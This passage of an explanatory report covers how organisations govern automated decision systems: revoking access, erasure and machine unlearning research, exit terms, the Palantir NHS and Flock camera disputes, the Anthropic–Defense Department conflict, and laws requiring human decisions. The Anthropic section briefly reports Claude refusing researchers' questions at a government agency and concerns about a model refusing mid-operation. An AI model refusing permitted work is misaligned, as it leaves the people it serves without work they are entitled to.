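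An office that buys an agent in December 2026 can therefore rely on standards for issuing narrow, short-lived tokens and revoking them at the server. It has to negotiate separately with each supplier and with the bank about how to handle sub-agents and pending work, and how to prove that everything has stopped.

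## Withdrawing data and ending a service

After the benefits office revokes the supplier's token, the supplier still has the claims it copied, and it may have trained a model on them. The office may also have come to depend on the scores. To get its data back and end the service, the office needs legal rights and another way to do the work.

### Consent, erasure and termination

Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, people who have consented to the use of their data can withdraw that consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal affects only later use of the data. Suppose a claimant agreed in January that the office could use her bank statements in a study of fraud, then withdrew her consent in June. The office has to stop using them for the study, but the results it calculated in the spring remain lawful.

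Article 17 requires an organisation to erase personal data in certain circumstances, such as when it no longer needs the data, has used it unlawfully, or has no other legal ground for using it after the person withdraws consent. The office may still keep what a law requires it to keep, or what it needs for a public task or a legal claim. It could therefore refuse to erase the entry for claim 4412 while an appeal is pending, and the claimant's lawyer would also want the entry kept.

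Many public bodies do not rely on consent to process personal data. Consent counts only if a person gives it freely, which is unlikely when a public authority asks for it, according to the GDPR's recitals. A claimant who needs the money for rent can hardly refuse. Relying on consent would also let someone with hidden income withdraw it when an inquiry opened. The office relies on a legal obligation or a public task, so the claimant has no consent to withdraw. Where it relies on a public task, she can object under Article 21, and the office must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. It probably has such grounds for checking her claim. She would have a better case against letting the supplier use her data to improve a product for other customers, because the office does not need that to pay her.

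The office, rather than the claimant, has the right to terminate the contract. If the supplier handles the data on the office's behalf, Article 28 says the contract must require the supplier to delete or return all personal data, as the office chooses, when the service ends. The Article does not mention models that the supplier has trained on the data.

### A record that has trained a model

Suppose the supplier trained risk model 3.2 on 200,000 old claims, and one of the claimants has won the right to have her data erased. Deleting her claim from the training data does not change the trained model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, in response to all the claims, so no single weight holds hers. In a simple scoring formula, one claim among 200,000 makes almost no difference. A large language model, however, can memorise rare passages of text, such as a name with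 an address, and reproduce them.

In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, declined to assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. To claim that it is, a developer has to show that the chance of anyone extracting the data, deliberately or through ordinary questions, is insignificant.

The surest remedy is to delete the record and retrain the model from scratch. This may take minutes for a small risk model, but it can cost many millions of dollars for a large language model. To reduce the work, *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each part and combining the models' answers. With 20 parts of 10,000 claims each, erasing one claim requires retraining only one of the 20 models. However, each model learns from less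 data, so accuracy may suffer, and the saving disappears if erasure requests affect every part at once.

Approximate unlearning is a way to avoid retraining a model from scratch. The developer trains the finished model a little further, penalising it for reproducing the unwanted information and rewarding it for keeping its other abilities. This takes much less computation than retraining, but the information may remain in the model even if it no longer appears in the model's answers.

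Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes information or only hides it. They applied several unlearning methods to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of those facts, and then asked about the others, which could not be guessed from the first group. The model recovered 88 per cent of its original accuracy, so most of the information had still been in the weights. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, got a similar result without retraining. They rounded the weights, as developers routinely do to save memory, and the share of unwanted knowledge that the models showed rose from 21 per cent on average to 83 per cent.

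In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues tested a more durable method, training a partly scrambled copy of a model to imitate the unlearned version. The copy resisted recovery about as well as a model retrained without the data, but the method still took 60 to 80 per cent of the computing needed for retraining. All these experiments removed bodies of knowledge from language models rather than one person's record, and newer methods may do better. For a small risk model, the office can simply ask for retraining. If a supplier offers approximate unlearning instead, the office should ask whether the information came back after further training and compression.

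A regulator can also order a company to delete the whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, did so in a 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever. According to the FTC's complaint, Everalbum had misled users about face recognition, kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts despite promising to delete them, and used customers' photos to develop face recognition technology. The order required Everalbum to delete the photos from deactivated accounts, the face data it had derived without express consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos. The company also had to confirm the deletions in sworn statements.

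Such an order did not require the FTC to show that anyone could recover a photo from a model. But it depends on the company knowing, and admitting, which models used which data. It also affects customers who did nothing wrong. If a regulator ordered the supplier to delete risk model 3.2, the benefits office would have to manage without the model's scores.

### Terms that make leaving possible

A right to terminate is of little use if ending the service would stop the office's work. Before signing, the office should settle the following points, most of which it can test while the supplier still wants to keep it as a customer.

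| Exit term | What to settle | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | How many days; whether the office needs a reason; what it would still owe | Calculate the final bill as if the office gave notice today |
| Data export | Whether it includes past scores, reasons and logs as well as claims; the file format | Load last month's export into another system |
| Transition help | How long the supplier keeps the service running after notice, and at what price | Ask for a plan with dates and named staff |
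| Deletion certificate | Which backups, subcontractors and trained models it covers, and by when | Have the supplier delete an invented claim, then look for it in later exports |
| Working alternative | Who or what does the job the day after the service ends | Handle a week's claims without scores |

A deletion certificate has the same weakness as a log the supplier writes, because it covers only the copies the supplier knows about and chooses to list. The office also needs to retrieve its logs before the supplier deletes anything, in case of later appeals.

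No contract clause can supply the working alternative, but for fraud scores one is fairly easy to arrange. The office could pay every claim as usual and have its officers check 500 a month, chosen at random or by simple rules. It would probably catch fewer people with hidden income, but nobody's rent would be late. If the same supplier also ran the software that stores claims and sends payments, leaving would be far harder.

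### Switching under the EU Data Act

In the EU, a public body or company no longer has to negotiate all of this. The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives customers of cloud services the right to switch to another provider or to their own computers. The Act covers software that a provider runs for customers over the internet, so it would probably cover the scoring service.

The contract may require at most two months' notice. The provider then has 30 days to complete the transfer, during which it must help the customer and keep the service running. If meeting that deadline is technically unfeasible, the provider must explain why within 14 working days of the request and may take up to seven months. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve data, after which the provider must erase it. An office that gave notice on 1 March 2027 could start the transfer by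 1 May, finish by 31 May and retrieve any remaining data until at least 30 June. If the provider took the full seven months, the transfer could last until 1 December.

Providers already cannot charge more for switching than it costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they cannot charge for it at all, even for moving data out. But they may impose a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, so switching can still be expensive. They also do not have to export trade secrets, so the office would leave with its claims and past scores but without the model that produced them.

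Some of these duties, including the ban on charges, do not apply to services that a provider has largely custom-built for one customer. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed wider exemptions for custom-made services under older contracts, and an office with such a contract should check whether those exemptions have become law. The rules give more protection to customers of standard products, though a large public body may depend most on a system built for it.

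### The break clause in Palantir's NHS contract

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, has had to decide whether it could do without a large supplier. In 2023 it awarded a £330 million contract for the Federated Data Platform to a consortium led by the American software company Palantir. The platform links hospital data and lets staff build applications for scheduling procedures and reducing waiting lists. A break clause allowed the government to leave when the initial term ended in early 2027. BNN Bloomberg's *UK reviewing Palantir’s NHS contract amid pressure to use break clause* (2026) reports that the government was carrying out a full review of the contract in June 2026.

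The UK decided to keep its NHS contract with Palantir. On 16 November the health minister James Frith told parliament that the contract would run until March 2029, according to The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029*. A new tender will start in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the final destination", according to UA.News' *Britain extends Palantir’s NHS contract until 2029*, but did not say whether Palantir could bid for the next contract.

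The reason had little to do with the wording of the clause. The Week's *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract* describes ministers concluding that removing Palantir would be "too disruptive", even though the Commons health committee had recommended against an extension. The platform's benefits are also in dispute:

- NHS England counted 139 hospital trusts as "live" on the software in June 2026, but 52 of them reportedly used none of its applications.
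- NHS England credited the discharge tool with a 15 per cent fall in delayed discharges, but the Health Foundation, a think tank, found no noticeable improvement compared with hospitals that did not use it.
- The Office for Statistics Regulation said in July that NHS England lacked sufficient evidence that the platform had directly caused the improvements it claimed.

On those figures, leaving would barely affect 52 trusts, but the other 87 might lose a good deal. Palantir credits the platform with more operations and faster discharges. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, is due to report on the platform's rollout and costs this winter.

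The government would have needed to begin an 18-month tender by September 2025 to have a replacement ready in March 2027, and even earlier to allow time for moving the data. The new timetable could cause the same problem. Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, puts the start of the tender in late 2027. If it began in October and took 18 months, it would end in April 2029, after Palantir's contract had expired. The government would then have to extend the contract again or go without the service for a time, unless the contract provided for support after it ended.

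europeanpowell's *One end date is not an exit*, a newsletter critical of Palantir, relays a claim by the campaign group Foxglove that the contract obliges the company to provide up to 24 months of bridging support after termination. If Foxglove is right, ministers could have used the break clause in early 2027 and kept the platform running until early 2029, roughly the end date they have chosen. They would also have been firmly committed to leaving while they looked for a replacement.

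Some of the dependence would remain under any supplier. TechRadar's *Will replacing Palantir solve the NHS's fragmented governance problem?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the vendor Optro, argues that a British replacement would inherit the same old hospital systems and the tangled connections between them. It also cites an official estimate that the programme will cost £1.1 billion over its lifetime and bring benefits worth £808 million, which is a reason to question the platform as well as the choice of supplier.

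### Flock Safety's number-plate cameras

American cities that use Flock Safety's cameras had a power they could use before their contracts ended. Flock, an Atlanta company, photographs passing cars and records each car's number plate and appearance, and where and when it was seen. Police can search these records, often including those from far beyond their own city. By August 2026 the network had more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network*.

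Flock told NPR for *Some cities are ditching license plate readers over immigration surveillance concerns* (2026) that each customer has "sole authority" over who can see its data. But many city officials later discovered that they had been sharing data more widely than they knew, and that federal agencies had searched their records. Santa Cruz, California, was one of several cities whose data went into Flock's national network without their officials' knowledge or intent, although state law forbids sharing such data with federal or out-of-state agencies.

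These surprises had several causes. Dodds reports in *Inside the AI police tech firm* that 75 per cent of Flock's customers were in the national network, where every member can search every other member's data. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, denied having federal contracts, but in August 2025 Flock admitted that it had run a pilot programme with US Customs and Border Protection. Langley later acknowledged that Flock had not created distinct permissions for federal users. Officials in Hillsborough, North Carolina, objected to contract language that they feared would let Flock disclose data to any government body or third party if it had a "good faith belief" that this was necessary.

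Much of this came to light through the search logs, which record the searching agency and its stated reason. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media found thousands of immigration-related searches that local police had made on behalf of federal agencies. In its own audits, Santa Cruz found what looked like such searches by other California police departments. A city cannot stop these searches by blocking federal agencies, because local officers with permitted access run them. The logs helped because some officers had entered "ICE", the initials of the federal immigration enforcement agency, or "immigration" as the reason. If they had entered something vaguer, such as "investigation", far fewer of these searches could have been identified.

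#### Tighter settings and cancellations

Flagstaff, Arizona, first tried to regain control by changing the settings. Its police left the national and state networks, limited sharing to two local agencies and cut retention from 30 days to 14. This did not reassure residents, and the council ended the contract. Santa Cruz ended its contract in January 2026. Oakland extended its contract with new safeguards, after its police said Flock had been responsible for 10 per cent of arrests.

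The number of cancellations then rose sharply. NPR counted at least 30 places that had switched off their cameras or cancelled their contracts between the start of 2025 and February 2026. Jalopnik's *The Number Of Cities That Have Dropped Flock Camera Contracts* cites a count of 149 cities and counties that cancelled, rejected or deactivated the cameras in the first eight months of 2026, more than half of them in August. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports 214 departures since 2021, including 90 in August 2026. Both counts rely on campaigners who oppose the cameras, and trackers classify departures differently, but both show the jump in August. Flock said early in 2026 that new police customers significantly outnumbered those leaving. Some places gave reasons other than privacy for leaving, such as a price increase in Oberlin, Ohio.

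A vote to end a Flock contract had very different effects across cities. In Alexandria, Virginia, the police chief notified Flock of the cancellation on a Tuesday in October, and the cameras were due to be shut off that Friday, according to Belmore's *Alexandria cancels Flock contract; license plate cameras go dark Friday* (2026). Midland, Texas, could end its contract at any time with 60 days' notice. Fox 7 Austin's *Midland becomes latest Texas city to end Flock camera contract* reports that the city will remove 71 cameras and save the second-year payment of $225,500.

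Columbia, Missouri, voted in November not to renew its Flock contracts, but they last until March and September 2027, and the mayor said the cameras would stay active until then. KBIA's *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety* (2026) reports that she also wants to look for another supplier with stronger privacy safeguards. A city that switches suppliers no longer depends on Flock, but its residents are still exposed because it collects the same data.

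San Diego has had the most difficulty with the equipment. KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) describes a unanimous council vote on 16 November to withdraw the police department's authority to use Flock. The vote followed news that the police had used the technology in an internal investigation to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he allegedly had an inappropriate relationship. The police deny any misuse and credit the city's 500 cameras with helping to solve 941 cases since 2023. The cameras share equipment with streetlights that another company, Ubicquia, supplies under a separate contract, so they will stay up until the city and Flock agree on their removal.

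Some officials covered cameras that were still in place. Excelsior Springs, Missouri, put bin bags over all 15 of its cameras the day after its council voted to leave, according to AutoSpies' *Missouri City Covers All Of It's Flock Cameras With Trash Bags*. Dodds reports that residents of a Chicago suburb caught Flock workers reinstalling cameras that the city had ordered removed, and that officials covered the lenses by hand. Flock disputed that it had broken the law. Bin bags are crude, but a city can apply them without the supplier's help, and anyone can see whether they are in place.

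A covered camera collects nothing new, but the old records remain until they are deleted. If a city kept records for 30 days and that setting stayed in place after its contract with Flock ended, its last images would be deleted within a month. Leaving Flock would not delete or recall any results that another police force had already saved to a case file. The city's log of who searched its records is the best guide to where those copies went.

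#### The August 2026 changes

Flock announced new controls in August 2026. It now recommends keeping data for seven days rather than 30, with an "Evidence Mode" that keeps particular records longer for active cases. Cities can restrict outside searches by type of offence, for example to block immigration enforcement. By the end of the year, all police customers must use a tool that looks for unusual searches, and officers must enter a case code except in emergencies. Flock will also automatically suspend users whose searches meet certain criteria for abnormal behaviour while their access is reviewed.

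The company argues that these changes protect privacy while keeping a tool that solves crimes. It says alerts are leads for officers to check, and reports fewer than nine errors per million alerts, though that figure counts only errors that people report. Savannah, Georgia, dismissed four police officers and two civilian staff in August after the audit tool exposed searches for acquaintances and relatives.

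The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) considers the shorter retention period a potential improvement, but recommends 48 hours and worries that Evidence Mode could preserve large amounts of data. Existing customers keep their old retention periods unless they change them. The ACLU also points out that officers got around an earlier safeguard by entering meaningless reasons in a text box, which Flock later replaced with a list. Santa Cruz council member Susie O'Hara objected that an officer could choose a more acceptable reason from the list. A case code should be harder to fake if someone compares it with the case file. Senator Ron Wyden called abuse of the product inevitable.

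Some failures lie outside Flock's control. In Wisconsin, police stopped Amber Newell at gunpoint in August because of an alert linking her car to a homicide. Milwaukee police were no longer looking for the car, but an employee had not removed the alert.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

A supplier may also want to prevent some uses of its product. Anthropic supplied the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, with versions of its language model Claude for national security work. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this prohibition as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly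 see how the Department used Claude.

In autumn 2025 the Department asked for a new term that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He warned that if it refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth issued the formal designation on 3 March.

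The Department holds that a supplier must not have a veto over military operations. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, complained that Anthropic's terms excluded battlefield management and weapons development, the things that military suppliers do. The limits he described are broader than the two in the California court's account. The Department also feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. As evidence, Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) mentions that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms.

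Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that military decisions belonged to the Department and that the company had never objected to a particular operation, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that Steptoe describes. He also repeatedly offered to help the Department switch suppliers. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, and the company worked with the government to resolve them.

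Two courts have reached different results under different statutes. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The court also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the separate designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act by two votes to one. As Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, that law covers risks from "any person". The majority held that it does not require hostile intent, while the dissenting judge thought it did.

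On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Department had announced its conclusion first and found reasons later (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, but no ruling on the request had been reported by 3 December. For now, the California injunction blocks the broader measures, but the Department may still exclude Anthropic from its own supply chain.

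Defence contractors must deal with the consequences although they were not party to the negotiations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that those who rely on Claude face legal risk and disruption. Contracting officers may ask them to remove Claude or certify that they do not use it, so contractors need to know which of their suppliers' products contain it. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* adds that the government could use the same power against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Such suppliers would have a strong reason to drop those restrictions before bidding.

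The disputed term gave Anthropic only weak control over the use of its product, because the company could neither see nor stop a breach. The Department remained free to choose another supplier, which the California court treated as undisputed. But leaving took time, and the Department required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months even while excluding the company as a risk.

The Americans whom the surveillance clause was meant to protect had the least control. They had no part in the contract and no obvious way to enforce it, and Anthropic could have bargained the clause away, as it did most of its other restrictions. A statute against such surveillance would bind the Department no matter which company supplied the model.

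## Laws that reserve decisions to people

Several laws now reserve decisions about individuals to human decision-makers, and a benefits office and its supplier cannot waive these requirements by agreement, as they could a contract clause. The laws differ in what they require the person to do, so an office can comply with one and still break another.

| What the rule demands | Example | What it would mean for the benefits office |
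|---|---|---|
| No solely automated decision | GDPR Article 22 | Someone who could change the result considers every hold |
| A named kind of person decides | California's SB 1120, on medical necessity | Only a qualified benefits officer may place a hold |
| Two people confirm | AI Act Article 14(5), on remote biometric identification | Two trained officers check every hold separately |
| A person reconsiders on request | Colorado's SB 26-189 | Claimants can ask for a review after the hold |

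Reconsideration on request is the only one of these that lets the software stop payments before anyone has looked at the case, so a claimant may miss her rent even if she later wins her review. It also takes officers by far the least work. If 50 of the month's 500 claimants ask for a review, officers read 50 files instead of 500, but the other 450 claimants get no protection, including those who did not understand the letter.

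### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. Refusing a loan qualifies, and stopping a benefit would too. The text gives people a right "not to be subject to" such decisions, which sounds as if they have to object, but the EU's Court of Justice reads it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. It has three exceptions:

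- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore bans some automated decisions and allows others with a right to reconsideration. The benefits office could place holds automatically only if a law authorised it, because it has no contract with claimants and cannot realistically rely on their consent.

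The office can also avoid the ban by involving a person in the process. Joint guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, last revised in 2018, requires this involvement to be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

#### The SCHUFA ruling

In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice rejected the argument that companies that only supply scores fall outside Article 22 because somebody else makes the decision. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused an applicant a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, kept the details secret and maintained that its customers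 made the decisions.

The Court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The judges also saw a gap in the law if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the applicant would then have had to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

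The ruling concerns contracts, so it does not settle how the law applies to a public office, but its reasoning is easy to apply to one. If the officers confirm all 500 holds every month, the supplier's score looks very much like the decision. The Court set no minimum rate of rejection. An office whose staff reject 150 of the 500 for reasons recorded in the file would have a good defence, while one whose staff reject five would struggle to defend itself. A claimant cannot see this pattern from her own case, so she would need the office's record of overrides to prove it.

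#### The Uber ruling

A process can also count as solely automated even if people review individual cases. Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. The company said that a specialist risk team investigated such cases and that two employees had to agree before a deactivation. A lower court in Amsterdam accepted this as human involvement in 2021.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown that its employees' role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge they had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before cutting off their access. The court held that Uber had to prove the review was real, and that agreement between two employees did not prove it, but it did not say that human review at Uber was always a sham. An office that wants to rely on its officers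 would therefore need records like the entry for claim 4412, although that entry, with its unopened payslip and 111 seconds, would probably count against the office.

#### Proposed and actual changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new text would have listed when solely automated decisions are allowed instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. It would also have let a company treat an automated decision as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. Regulators read the current exception more strictly, so a company that could easily have a person decide has trouble claiming that automation is necessary.

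The member states appear to have dropped this change. The campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the changes to Article 22 were missing from the first compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes several changes to the GDPR in that position, from pseudonymised data to breach reporting, but none to Article 22. The existing Article 22 applies for now, but the proposal could return because the Council still has to negotiate with the Parliament, which had not adopted its own position when The Paypers covered the vote in *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*.

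The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. They define a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and anyone applying that test must consider how far profiling produced the result. Ministers can specify further what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act lifts the ban on most solely automated decisions, provided that organisations tell people about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The old restrictions survive mainly for sensitive data, such as health information, so a British benefits office could automate many housing claims more freely than disability claims.

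### Human oversight in the AI Act

The AI Act rarely requires a person to make a decision. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

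The supplier of the fraud score would have to build a screen that shows what a score of 91 is based on and a way to reject the score, and the office would have to assign oversight to someone trained to use both. Neither Article requires an officer to approve each hold, so a supervisor who watches the pattern of scores and can halt them might be enough. These duties apply from December 2027 to uses in Annex III, such as benefits and employment.

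#### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) is much stricter about remote biometric identification, for example when a camera in a railway station matches a passer-by to a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the Act's recitals, the two may come from different organisations, one may be the system's operator, and automatic log entries can be enough to record the checks.

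Most of the benefit comes from the requirement that the officers check each match "separately". Suppose each officer wrongly accepts 30 out of 100 false matches. If they judge independently, about nine get past both of them. If the second officer sees the first one's approval and goes along with it, all 30 get through. The extra check also means that the police lose a correct match whenever either officer rejects it.

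EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. Authorities most want to use the technology in these fields, so the exception could exempt much of its use. Under Article 26(10), police may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the output of a system that searches recorded footage.

#### A person in the process and high-risk status

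Suppliers have an incentive to argue that their system is not high-risk because a person makes the final decision. They can cite Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, which exempts systems listed in Annex III that pose no significant risk, including those that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Examples are software that sorts incoming documents or polishes work a person has already finished.

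The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 state that human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status. That seems the better reading, because Articles 14 and 26 set out how providers and deployers must arrange human oversight of high-risk systems, and those articles would have little effect if oversight removed that status. An Annex III system that profiles people is also always high-risk under the Act, which would cover a score built from a claimant's bank deposits. The guidelines are only a draft, and even a final version would not bind the courts.

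### California

#### Doctors and insurers

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue, to decide for a health insurer whether treatment is medically necessary. This person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software may help, but it may not base its determination solely on data about groups of patients, or deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity.

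The last rule restricts only harmful decisions, so an insurer can let software approve a scan in seconds. Read literally, the word "delay" may also cover software that only puts a request in a long queue for a doctor. The statute specifies who must decide and what material they must consider, but it sets no minimum time for reading the file. The lawsuits over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients need care after leaving hospital, concern denials of the kind that SB 1120 is meant to prevent.

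#### Discipline and dismissal

From 1 July 2027, SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", covers discipline and dismissal by public and private employers of any size. National Law Review calls California the first American state to require meaningful human oversight of such decisions. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a large coalition of labour organisations supported the bill, and industry groups led by the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

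The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, works in steps:

1. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee.
2. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision, for example with personnel files, the employee's work or witness interviews.
3. The employer may not base the decision on the output if nobody can corroborate it, or if the reviewer concludes that it is wrong, misleading or leaves something out.
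4. When it tells the employee of a decision that relied primarily on the system, it must give written notice of that reliance, confirm that a person corroborated the output and name someone to contact.

The employee can then request a meaningful description of the personal data that the system used. Crowell & Moring's *California's “No Robo Bosses Act” Is Now Law* (2026), a law firm's guide, warns employers that rubber-stamping will not satisfy the Act. But the Act lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data that produced the output. If a faulty time clock made an employee look late on 14 days, a manager who checks the clock's records will find 14 late arrivals and corroborate the mistake. To catch it, she would have to talk to somebody or check another source, which the Act permits but does not require.

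Once someone has shown that a system was used in the decision, the burden of proof falls on the employer, which must show that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The sentence that shifts the burden uses the phrase "disciplinary or deactivation decision", whereas the rest of the Act refers to discipline and termination. Crowell & Moring treat the phrase as covering terminations, which is almost certainly what the legislature meant. An employer's lawyer may still argue that the burden does not shift in a redundancy case, since redundancy involves no discipline.

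The word "deactivation" is probably left over from earlier versions of the bill. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that those versions covered deactivated workers as well as dismissed employees, entitled them to a copy of 12 months of their data, and let them sue. The final Act protects only employees, entitles them to a description of the data, and leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. California law treats most app-based drivers as independent contractors, so the Act usually wouldn't protect drivers like those who won in Amsterdam. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, though a court can also award punitive damages. An employer and a union can agree to opt out if their contract has its own protection from algorithmic management.

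#### The privacy agency's regulations

The California Privacy Protection Agency has separate regulations on automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. Businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations apply when technology replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

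- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If nobody meets all three conditions, the business must give notice beforehand, explain the logic on request and, for a decision such as dismissal, either let people opt out or offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. These rules cover contractors as well as employees, but only at businesses large enough to fall under the state's privacy law. A business that complies with SB 947 must still meet these requirements, as Crowell & Moring point out.

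### Colorado

In May 2026 Colorado replaced an earlier AI act with a narrower one, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). It applies when automated technology is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision, including decisions about employment, insurance, lending and public benefits. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people or recommending a result. A score will usually meet that definition if a manager weighs it seriously along with other evidence.

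The deployer must tell people that it uses the technology. If a decision is adverse, it must also explain the technology's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can then ask for meaningful human review. Under the Act's definition, the reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and "not default to the system output".

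That definition would have suited a rule that applies before the decision, but in Colorado the review comes afterwards, on request, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Act does not define that phrase, and a company that has rejected thousands of applicants will probably argue that reviewing every rejection is not reasonable. People can have false personal data corrected, but not a score or a prediction. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, usually after giving the company 60 days to correct the violation.

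The Act covers public benefits but excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. If the benefits office were in Colorado, the Act might cover a score for how much money a household needs but not the fraud score that stops the household's payments.

The Act is due to apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a pending legal challenge by Elon Musk's xAI could delay the Act. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the US Department of Justice intervened in support of a large AI developer's lawsuit against the earlier act, after President Trump criticised that act as excessive state regulation.

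### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government decides where it needs a person by looking at what is at stake. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an internal policy and not a statute, covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment. A department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system to one of four levels:

| Level | Expected effects | May the system decide alone? |
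|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | Yes |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | Yes |
| III | High; ongoing and hard to reverse | No, a person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high; irreversible | No, a person makes the final decision |

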